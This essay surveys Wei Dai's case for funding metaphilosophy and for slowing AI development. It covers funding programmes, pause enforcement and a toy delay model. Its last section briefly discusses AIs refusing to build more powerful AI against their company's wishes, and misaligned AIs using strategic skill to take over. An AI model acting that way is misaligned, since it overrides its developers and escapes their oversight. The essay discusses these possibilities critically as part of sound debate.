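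Dai thought this was a long way from humanity having the problem under control. Only A and B give a reason to think it needs little work. A's reason depends on one forecast, and nobody can assess B's until B publishes it. C and D may be right about how to spend their own time, but if everyone reasons as D does, nobody will work on the subject. These are only four of Dai's acquaintances, and their views are three years old.

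Replying to the post, Leahy gave more practical reasons. He said that there were no good institutions, groups or funding for such work, and that anyone who pushes a strange idea uses up credibility they could have used to promote a practical one. He suggested imagining the conversation with a politician worried about job losses. Dai had thought of starting a prize or grant programme with his own money, but was inclined not to because he was unsure of getting any return and thought an idea should attract attention on its merits, not because its author paid for it.

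Many academic philosophers study decision theory, population ethics and the nature of reasons, but far fewer connect these subjects to AI. In *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing*, Weinberg (2026) quotes Seth Lazar, the new series' executive editor, as saying that philosophy of AI has often sat on the margins of the discipline and that many people in it have had to work basically on their own. The series will have an annual volume and a conference in Washington.

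### Problems that decision-makers can't see

Dai gave a more general explanation in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). Legible safety problems are easy for company leaders and policymakers to understand, so they are unlikely to release an AI while those problems remain unsolved. They may still release one with unsolved illegible problems, which are obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Researchers and funders tend to miss illegible problems too, so these are usually neglected.

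Suppose a company will release a powerful AI as soon as it has solved every safety problem its leaders recognise. They recognise one problem, which will take three years to solve, and overlook another, which will take five. The AI comes out after three years, two years too early. If extra researchers solve the recognised problem in two years, the AI comes out three years too early. If someone instead convinces the leaders that the overlooked problem is real, the AI comes out after five years with both problems solved.

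Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. He says he noticed the argument while trying to understand why he felt bad that Carlsmith was joining Anthropic, even though he had long wanted more philosophers in AI alignment. He decided that he really wanted philosophers to work on illegible problems, above all by making them legible. A reader pointed out that someone could do this from inside Anthropic. Carlsmith's essay on human-like philosophy, which he published after joining, is arguably an example.

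The argument relies on leaders being willing to wait, and one reader doubted that they are. About a week after Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. If the company in the example would release its AI after three years regardless, solving the recognised problem sooner would do no harm, and explaining the other one would not delay the release. Dai also acknowledges a different point, which Christiano made in a similar debate, that researchers may have to solve a legible problem first to learn how to solve a less legible one.

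Dai's reasons for avoiding legible problems are weaker than his reasons for explaining illegible ones. Explaining a problem could help even if no company ever waits, because people who have heard of it are more likely to put AI systems to work on it later. But Dai has had little success explaining such problems so far. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, he says that AI philosophical competence seems "largely still illegible and hence neglected". He has some hope that future AI advisers might understand such problems when human leaders don't, but those advisers would have to be good at philosophy.

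### Three kinds of research

People who agree that the problem deserves funding may still favor very different work. Some would study what philosophy is, some would look for ways to train and test AI systems in philosophy, and others would try to answer particular questions before someone makes an irreversible choice that depends on the answers.

An essay competition shows what the first two look like in practice. In April 2024, Cotton-Barratt and the research group AI Impacts announced $25,000 in prizes (*Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*). The competition attracted 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, published that October. The judges gave $7,000 to Rudolf Laine, $6,000 to Thane Ruthenis, $4,000 to Chris Leong, $3,000 to Gabriel Recchia, and $500 each to ten runners-up. Dai had planned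 to be a judge but withdrew because of timing.

Ruthenis believes that the lack of a working definition of philosophy is the main obstacle both to automating it and to building a larger field that would attract funding. The judges admired the ambition of his essay but had doubts about the result. David Manley, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, thought Ruthenis had defined one characteristic thing that philosophers do rather than philosophy itself. Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, thought the essay theorised about philosophy without showing deep familiarity with the discipline. Linh Chi Nguyen, who studies AIs' decision theories, had reservations about such foundational work in general because it takes so long to have any effect. Dai's experience supports her view, since he wrote in 2023 that he wasn't making much progress by himself.

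Ruthenis argues, on the other side, that when a field already has good concepts, several people often make the same discovery at about the same time, so adding or losing one researcher hardly matters. Finding the concepts more often depends on a few people. If that is right, work on the theory of philosophy is unlikely to succeed, but a single extra researcher could make a large difference.

Leong's essays compare four ways to make AI wise. Developers could train it to imitate people they consider wise, or reward it using human demonstrations and feedback. They could work out the principles of wisdom and build an adviser that follows them, or give decision-makers a large selection of wise sayings and anecdotes in the hope that some of it helps. Nguyen found this overview more useful than Leong's original argument for imitation. Manley asked whether people should want AIs whose apparently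 deep insights they trust without being able to follow the reasoning, which is a problem for every approach. If such an AI advised against filling the star systems, nobody could tell whether the advice reflected real insight or only sounded wise.

Testing is also difficult because the testers' standards can change. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years as they judged anonymous philosophical responses and talked about AI. They increasingly recognised that AI was formally competent, but they also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have been learning what matters or protecting their profession. Sixteen people are too few to settle which, but a test that fixes its criteria in advance would at least make the shift visible.

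Thornley and the philosopher Zachary Goodsell started an AI Philosophy Competition in 2026, partly to let philosophers see for themselves what AI can do. In *A Request from an AI*, Weinberg (2026) reports that an AI agent calling itself Clips wrote to him about the rules. Clips had produced an essay of about 2,300 words, but every entry needs a human custodian who gives a real name and email address.

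Most hard philosophical questions could wait for better thinkers if the choices that depend on them could wait too. For example, people could decide after the first powerful AIs arrive whether adding a life improves the world only if that life's welfare is above some critical level, so long as nobody launches probes to settle space before then. Leaving a question for later is riskier when its answer affects what would count as a catastrophic mistake and nobody has an objective way to check that answer. The first AIs that people rely on will then act on some attitude to the question, and may pass it on to the AIs they help to build. An AI could start with the wrong attitude even if it doesn't harm its users and is excellent at everything people can test.

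Suppose an early AI, wary of being corrupted, commits itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would want. It defines "wisest" as having unlimited time and information but the same rules for weighing evidence. Ten years later it finds that those rules were mistaken. It is still committed to following them, so its precaution has locked in an error. Research on how to write such a commitment would have to come before the AI makes one. Research on other questions about reflection, such as when an intuition deserves trust and when a change of mind is progress, would also have to come early, because an AI will be using some answer to them from its first day.

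### What funders have paid for

The money has grown since 2024, though little of it is for the theory of philosophy.

| Programme | Funding | Year | Main subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts essay competition | $25,000 in prizes | 2024 | Automating wisdom and philosophy |
| Global Priorities Research Group, London School of Economics | $5.3 million | 2026 | Which problems matter most, above all those that advanced AI raises |
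| Artificial Consciousness Initiative, University of Toronto | A large grant | 2026 | Whether AI systems could be conscious, and their moral status |
| AIDE Summer, Boston | $580,000 | 2026 | Training about ten PhD students a year in AI ethics and the philosophy of science of AI |

In October, Weinberg (2026) reported in *New Philosophy of AI Initiatives* that both university groups were hiring. The foundation Good Ventures is funding the London group, which Andreas Mogensen and Teruji Thomas will lead. The group also plans foundational research on value and rational choice, and on how to weigh the interests of humans, animals and perhaps artificial beings. Longview Philanthropy is funding the Toronto group. In December, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation renewed its support for the Boston programme, according to *Philosophers Win Grant to Continue Philosophy of AI Summer Graduate Training Program*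 (Weinberg, 2026).

These grants cover several of the questions on Dai's list, including moral status, which matters most if the star systems will hold simulated minds. But of the items in the table, only the essay competition is about doing philosophy well, whether by people or machines, and its prizes totaled less than half a percent of the London grant.

Forethought comes closer to Dai's subject. Besides MacAskill's work on what kind of society to aim for, it hosted Bentham's Bulldog as a visiting scholar while they wrote their essays on AI philosophy. In November 2026 it published Cotton-Barratt's article on types of automated alignment work and Stefan Torges's article on how long the Long Reflection would be, subtitled AI "can speed up learning, but it cannot speed up becoming". Readers of Dai disagree about whether Forethought's work counts as metaphilosophy.

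### Objections to funding it

Early human effort may add very little if AI systems soon do philosophy much faster than people. Suppose 50 researchers work for four years, a total of 200 person-years. If 100,000 copies of an AI then each worked ten times as fast as a person, they would do the same amount of work in under two hours.

In *AI for Philosophy*, Strohmaier (2026) predicts that AI systems will drive a significant portion of philosophical research, making philosophy a discipline that needs a lot of capital. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros argued in 2021 that philosophers should help develop AI for philosophy, but they had in mind tools that support human philosophers. They have since built a prototype called Pensatura, described in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026), that does much more of the philosophical work itself. It looks up sources, develops arguments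 and examines objections, and it records each argument with its premises and a claim about how they support the conclusion. It uses about two billion tokens (pieces of words) a day, roughly the text of 15,000 books, though much of that is probably the system rereading its own material.

The calculation counts hours, though, and AI's many hours will be of little use if its reasoning is bad. Somebody has to be able to tell whether it is. Clay is asking philosophers to help define what would make Pensatura's philosophy a success, and he could hardly leave that to Pensatura. People can also read only so much. If every argument gets three objections, each objection gets three replies, and so on, the tenth round alone has 59,049 entries. People would have to let the AI choose which ones to show them, or accept its conclusion.

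Thornley has put a similar objection to Dai. He thinks it fairly likely that corrigible AI assistants could help a lot with the hard questions, for instance by setting out every serious objection to each view and the replies to it. This is a good reason not to fund much research now on whether welfare has a critical level, because AI could probably do most of that work later and the choice can wait. It is a much weaker reason not to fund work on tests, training data and the attitudes that AIs start with, since those determine how good the later work will be.

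Leahy complained that philosophy gets nowhere without feedback from the world. He thinks someone who solved metaphilosophy should be able to do astonishing things, such as inventing new forms of science very quickly or building organisations that last for generations. He therefore advised Dai to start by building a company or institution. This is a serious objection to funding theory, because theorists have few ways to find out that they are wrong. It is weaker against work on testing, where researchers can check whether a new measure predicts how independent experts will rate an argument. Dai also saw an advantage in a subject that changes little in the world. He thought studying metaphilosophy was less likely to cause harm than any other AI-related work he could do, and he pointed out how much harm people have done in the name of good.

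In 2023 Leahy also called metaphilosophy important but less urgent than regulation and AI safety, because he expected humanity to die without very rapid progress on them. Dai replied that extinction isn't the worst possible outcome, and that he was a bit more scared of surviving into a dystopia run by an AI aligned only in a narrow technical sense. Leahy considered such outcomes extremely unlikely and thought ordinary decent values would prevent most of them.

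It could still make sense for some people to work on the later danger even if Leahy is right about the order. Few philosophers could do an engineer's job in AI safety, so paying them to do philosophy takes few people away from that work. If a thousand people worked on the urgent dangers and ten on the later one, moving ten of the thousand across would shrink the first group by 1% and double the second. But money is easier to move than people, and a funder who expects a catastrophe within five years could reasonably spend nearly all their money on preventing it.

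The last difficulty is that solving philosophy is too broad a project for anyone to carry out. One critic of Dai accepts that some people should work on metaphilosophy, but argues that their aim has to be much narrower than solving every problem or finding a perfect standard of truth. The critic worries that a problem defined so broadly will never be solved, and that people will then use this to justify very costly policies. Another reader answered that narrowing the aim too early would lead researchers back to the strategies they wanted an alternative to.

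Some narrow projects would be useful whichever of them is right. A funder could pay philosophers to answer the disease case after seeing both wordings, and to record each argument that changed their minds and why. Dai thinks training data captures very little of how philosophers change, and these records would supply some of what is missing. Other researchers could list commitments that no early AI should make. A funder could put most of the money into projects like these and still support a few people working on what philosophy is. Almost no one funds that much now.

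## Unsolved philosophy as a reason to slow AI development

Philosophy research helps only if its results arrive before the decisions they should inform. Dai has guessed that solving metaphilosophy may take several decades, and few people expect AI companies to wait that long. He would therefore like to slow the companies down as well as speed up the research.

The usual argument for slowing AI development is about control. Carlsmith states in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026) that making AI safe takes time, and that developers will fail if they don't have enough time at each stage to make sure the next AIs won't destroy humanity. This argument loses its force once someone can build AIs that reliably do what people want.

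Dai thinks that going through the transition to advanced AI without solving metaphilosophy, or without AIs that can reach correct philosophical conclusions on their own, is "enormously risky, even if we have corrigible AIs helping us". Suppose every AI does what its user wants. The AIs speed up technology, so questions that might have come up in the 2200s, such as what people owe to simulated minds, come up in the 2030s. The AIs also produce more arguments about these questions than anyone can read, and many users let them draw the conclusions. People could then fill the star systems for a bad reason, even though they never lost control of the AIs.

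### The Long Self-Correction

In July 2026 Dai named his alternative the Long Self-Correction. He thinks "AI pause" leaves open how long the pause should last and what it is for. People usually say it is for making AI safer, but in *The Long (Self-)Correction* he writes that "the deeper problem is that humans aren't safe", meaning that people can't yet be trusted to build or oversee powerful AIs, or to serve as the model for an AI's goals. He objects to "Long Reflection" because it suggests that people only need more time to think, or AIs that sincerely help them think.

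Dai thinks people first have to correct their flaws, such as being bad at philosophy and easy to manipulate, and that they may not succeed. Some readers found the name he chose for this process Orwellian and suggested gentler ones, such as "long healing". He replied that he wanted it to sound somewhat negative, because humanity is starting from a very flawed state and should be wary of doing anything highly consequential.

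One reader defended the word "pause", arguing that supporters of a pause deliberately leave its purpose open because they disagree about the long-term solution but all need time to choose one and carry it out. Dai thought this made sense and said he didn't want to replace "pause" where it fits better.

Dai's post says little about what people would do during the delay, but he has been more specific in comments on the case for pausing now. He suggested that people could work on metaphilosophy and the philosophical competence of AIs, urge AI companies to consider building AIs that are unsure about morality and want to do what is actually good, and look for ways to make such AIs safer for humans. Another commenter understood his preferred plan to include making people more intelligent.

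For the longer term, Dai hopes that the slow improvement of the past will continue if people preserve the conditions for it and give nobody the power to end it permanently. Since he calls that improvement mysterious, he can't say how likely it is to continue. But people can avoid destroying a process they don't understand, so his hope supports preventing irreversible changes more than it supports expecting the correction to succeed.

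A reader proposed the easier goal of preventing only mistakes that nobody can undo, such as an AI takeover, which wouldn't require improving people much. The reader argued that societies learn by trial and error, so they should correct their other mistakes by default as long as those are small and slow enough to survive. This goal would still rule out many of the steps that Dai wants to delay. But it probably underrates value corruption, because people whose values have changed for the worse won't see anything to correct.

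People also disagree about when to pause. One commenter thought a pause could plausibly do ten times as much good if it came when AI was already capable enough to help with the problems. Dai asked why there should be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would set a precedent and build the machinery for a later one, and that if people used it to make AIs better at philosophy, those AIs would be more useful then. Without an early pause, he expects a later one to begin with AIs that speed up mathematics, coding and the manipulation of people much more than they speed up philosophy. These AIs might even slow philosophy down by producing bad ideas that sound convincing. But he has also noted that AI could plausibly speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

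### What has to come first

Ord replied that he strongly agreed with Dai and saw the two proposals as parts of the same process. Dai's list is mostly about improving people's abilities, which a Long Reflection would have to do anyway. Ord would add scientific knowledge to the list, especially about the limits of what humanity can achieve and the trade-offs along each route.

Ord also told Dai, who had long wondered about this, that he had meant the Long Reflection to come before superintelligence, and that he thinks MacAskill had too. He argues that humanity doesn't have to take the risk of building superintelligence, and that an ideally managed world would instead develop many narrower and safer tools, in the spirit of Wikipedia and theorem provers. Ideally the process would last thousands of years. Dai was a bit surprised by how close their views were, because *The Precipice* had sounded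 much more optimistic to him. Ord answered that his views had sharpened since the book, and that he hadn't explicitly thought about many of the flaws when he wrote it.

Ord and Dai still disagree about the order. Ord would reach existential security first. He compares this to dealing with the fires already burning, and preparing for new ones, before beginning to reflect. Dai believes that humanity will be secure only once the Self-Correction is largely finished. Even without any outside danger, a world that had abolished nuclear weapons and could stop any pandemic would lose its future if one persuasive ideology won over everybody and ended the debate. Ord accepts that eliminating every trap before reflecting is a simplification, since people would have to learn about some traps along the way.

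*Long reflection*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, describes a more general objection to reducing catastrophic risk first and reflecting later. Some measures that reduce the risk also close off options. For example, a world government might prevent a nuclear war and then prove impossible to remove. People would already be making permanent choices before the reflection began.

MacAskill now prefers the broader idea of a viatopia, his name for a halfway stage on the way to a near-best future. Forethought's essay on the subject compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do with their life but gets a good education to keep their options open. A viatopia might have material abundance, the ability to avoid war, very low levels of catastrophic risk, and public debates in which better arguments tend to win. The main difference from Ord is that Ord counts superintelligence among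 the steps to delay, while MacAskill asks what to aim for once it arrives, as in the title of one version of the essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*

Dai doubts that the debates would work. He writes that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, that most lack the ability or the philosophical tradition to reflect on their values in a positive way, and that AI seems likely to make this worse, or at least not sufficiently better. He was also surprised that MacAskill wants a pause only after AI has reached human level. MacAskill has estimated that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is 5–10% of what it could be, and Dai thinks many of the chances to raise that figure come early in the transition. Waiting until AI reaches human level makes more sense for someone who expects AIs at that level to be good philosophers.

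### What a century of delay might be worth

A simple model with invented numbers shows what the choice between acting now and delaying depends on. Suppose that if people act now, there is a 50% chance that they lock in a philosophical error that halves the future's value. The future is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 on average. If a century of delay cuts the chance of error to 30%, the average rises to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

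But something else, such as an engineered pandemic, might destroy humanity while it waits. If the risk is 0.1% a year, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the century, and waiting is worth 0.85 × 0.905, or about 0.77, which is slightly better than acting now. If the risk is 0.2% a year, the chance of survival is about 82%, and waiting is worth about 0.70, which is worse than acting now. The break-even point is about 0.125% a year.

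Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year as an illustrative figure for existential risks other than AI. Nobody can estimate such risks well enough to tell 0.1% from 0.2%, so the model can't settle the question. Its result also depends heavily on factors it leaves out.

| What changes in the model | Act now | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (0.1% risk a year, ending when people act) | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| The risk is 0.2% a year | 0.75 | 0.70 |
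| The risk is 0.2% a year and lasts all century, even if people act now | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| The risk is 0.2% a year, but 20 years of waiting is enough to cut the chance of error to 35% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| People first cut the risk to 0.01% a year | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| The risk is 0.1% a year, but waiting doesn't reduce the chance of error | 0.75 | 0.68 |

The third row matters because the original model assumes that acting now ends the other risks at once. Carlsmith expects safe superintelligence to reduce them eventually, but he wouldn't be surprised if the first years after its arrival were still dangerous. The fourth row suggests that a short delay can be worthwhile even when waiting a century isn't. The fifth supports Ord's order, because little is lost by waiting once humanity is secure. If Dai is right that flawed people remain a danger to themselves throughout, the risk in that row is too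 low.

The model also leaves out people alive today. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population, and a safe superintelligence might save many of them. Carlsmith discusses a 2026 analysis in which Bostrom counts only the interests of existing people and concludes that a slowdown should generally last a few years at most. Carlsmith himself gives great weight to future generations. But delay might also make people less likely to lose control of AI, a benefit the model doesn't count either. The model assumes that people can enforce a delay and would think at least as well during it as they do now.

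### Would a waiting world stagnate?

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, denies that there could be such a quiet interval. He argues that many small, correlated choices often add up within a few decades to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. In his view, stopping all such changes for centuries would take much more intrusive coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and would amount to a world government. People would also get used to a static world of debate, and many would come to see it as ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the reflection might last forever. Hanson quotes Felix Stocker, who asked why people who had managed 10,000 years of collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

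Ord calls the charge that a reflecting world must be static a straw man. He says neither he nor MacAskill proposed banning all new technology until the reflection ended, only delaying radical steps such as superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. This answers the charge, but ordinary social change would continue. After a thousand years of it, the people who decide what to do with the star systems could have values as far from ours as ours are from those of medieval peasants, even if no one had taken any of the radical steps.

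Hanson has described an "Age of Em", in which copies of human minds run on computers and compete for work. In the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader argued that even an endless reflection would be better than extinction or a competitive future that drifts far from human values. Hanson answered that the Age of Em contains a great deal that he values, probably more than today's world does, and that he would prefer an unconstrained version of it to an eternal reflection. He also wasn't confident that constraints imposed after a long reflection would improve it. The dispute is therefore partly about what is valuable, which is the question the reflection was supposed to answer.

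A different worry is that waiting would make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that war and commerce have rewarded groups that understood the world. Without that pressure, the ideas that spread would be those that are fun to believe or that punish unbelievers. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at each other's expense, and they would use moral arguments as weapons. The essay cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which produced no great advance that its writer knows of. It proposes pursuing reflection, economic growth and space settlement at the same time.

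One reader of the essay added that altruists often form their values in response to urgent problems, and that people in a world without such problems might turn out differently, for better or worse.

Ord's narrower proposal avoids much of this, because firms could still compete and scientists could still experiment. It is also doubtful that competition helps much with moral questions. It has improved aeroplanes, but armies and companies can succeed with very bad values, and no market would penalise a mistake about critical levels. If people began settling space while still thinking about it, launching the first probes would be irreversible.

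Bentham's Bulldog tries to avoid stagnation by making the reflection much shorter. *For A Deep Reflection* accepts that nobody could freeze progress for 1,000 years while people reflect, but suggests that AI might get through more reflection in a few years than humans could in a thousand. This only helps if the AIs reason well about philosophy, which Dai doubts.

### Knowing when to stop

In the comments on Dai's post, one reader asked how anyone would know when humans are safe. Another suggested deriving equations for the tension between technology and society, testing them against history, and calling people safe when the model showed a stable system. A sceptic suspected the answer was "never", which would make the proposal a non-starter.

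Dai has proposed that a first pause, at least, should end only after people have learned to build aligned AIs that are competent at philosophy and strategy. To apply this condition, people would have to recognise philosophical competence, and nobody has a reliable test for it.

Requiring certainty would set the bar too high. Carlsmith makes this point about pauses meant to secure control, which some advocates would end only after a formal proof of safety or an extremely thorough consensus. Because waiting is also risky, he wants people to keep weighing the benefits and drawbacks of another year. In the model, with a risk of 0.1% a year and a future worth 0.85, waiting one more year lowers expected value by about 0.00085. An error loses half the future's full value, so waiting is worthwhile if the extra year cuts the chance of error by more than about 0.17 percentage points.

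Under this rule, people could resume development with philosophy still unsolved. But they would need to estimate the chance of error, and no experiment could tell them what it is. Overconfident people would underestimate it and resume too soon, as Dai fears.

Contrary to one objection, an insoluble problem would not justify an endless pause under the same rule. If no amount of thought can reduce the chance of error, waiting only adds risk, as in the last row of the table, and people should act. The pause would be endless only if people insisted on waiting until philosophy was solved. In Ord's version, they would delay a dangerous technology only until they are sure that the risk is low, or that they can't avoid it, or until they can make a safer version.

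People in the middle of a delay can't easily tell an insoluble problem from a slow one, since a century without progress on population ethics could happen in either case. They could at least make the delay expire unless renewed, using the kind of sunset clause that Carlsmith mentions as a protection against entrenched power. This would make it harder for a small group to prolong the delay forever, which Hanson fears, but might make it easier for them to end it too soon.

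### How long a pause could last

Governments may not be able to hold AI back for anything like a century. Carlsmith thinks their best option is to control the specialised chips that AI companies need, since very few firms can make them. But researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from fewer chips. According to an estimate he cites, the computing power needed for a given level of performance has halved about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with 10% of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1% in about four and a half. Such progress would probably be slower during a pause. Even so, Carlsmith is fairly confident only about pauses of a few years, and sees serious obstacles to pauses lasting decades.

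Those few years might be the most valuable ones for the control problem, but they would help metaphilosophy much less if Dai's guess that it needs several decades is right. A short pause could still give researchers time to work on what determines how AIs approach philosophy from the start.

Countries may also be less willing to pause AI development to work on philosophy than to make sure they can control AI. Carlsmith imagines two rival countries for which the risk of extinction is 10% if both go slowly, and 50% or 60% if one rushes ahead alone to build superintelligence, depending on which one. A country whose rival is waiting may prefer to wait as well, because rushing would add at least 40 percentage points to the chance that everyone dies, including its own citizens. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does.

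This reasoning works because both governments want to avoid extinction, but a philosophical error may not look like a disaster to the government that makes it. If its leaders are sure of their values, they will see an AI that spreads those values across the galaxy as a prize for winning the race. They have a reason to wait only if they think they might be wrong.

Enforcement is a particular problem for Dai because his plan depends on nobody having the power to permanently derail humanity's progress. An authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere for a century would come close to having that power. To be sure that nobody was secretly improving AI algorithms, governments would need surveillance so extensive that Carlsmith finds it extremely scary in itself. He also worries that international restraint might concentrate control over AI in a single country or coalition.

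### AIs that advise a halt

AIs themselves might help slow AI development. Dai's *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* sets out his "narrow path" in more detail. Strategically competent AIs might realise that recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build ever better AIs, is too dangerous because they aren't good enough at alignment, philosophy or strategy. They might then persuade people to stop, or help them to stop. AIs that were still weak at philosophy could take this path if they recognised their weakness, just as someone who can't check a proof may know that they can't.

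Dai thinks strategic competence has some of the same problems as philosophical competence, since grand strategy gets little real-world feedback and training depends on human judges. But he suggests it may be easier to teach, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and it builds on the smaller-scale planning that AIs already learn.

He distinguishes this from proposals that AIs should refuse to work on more powerful AI. Refusing would go against the company's wishes, and the company could probably train it away. On the narrow path, the AIs advise and the humans decide. The approach assumes that roughly human-level AIs are already aligned. If they aren't, better strategy would make it easier for them to take over, as Dai acknowledges.

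One commenter argued that the bottleneck is coordination, because plenty of people already see that building superintelligence now is a bad idea but can't coordinate the world. The commenter thought AIs would have more influence than these people, but expected that in most cases where AIs managed to stop self-improvement, it would be because they had taken over. Another commenter was fairly worried that companies would succeed in training AIs to be biased against accurate assessments of the risk.

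Dai also points out that political leaders and the public might not think to ask an AI whether to stop AI development, or believe its answer if they did. Different AIs could give different people very different answers, and he wonders what Grok tells Elon Musk about philosophy.
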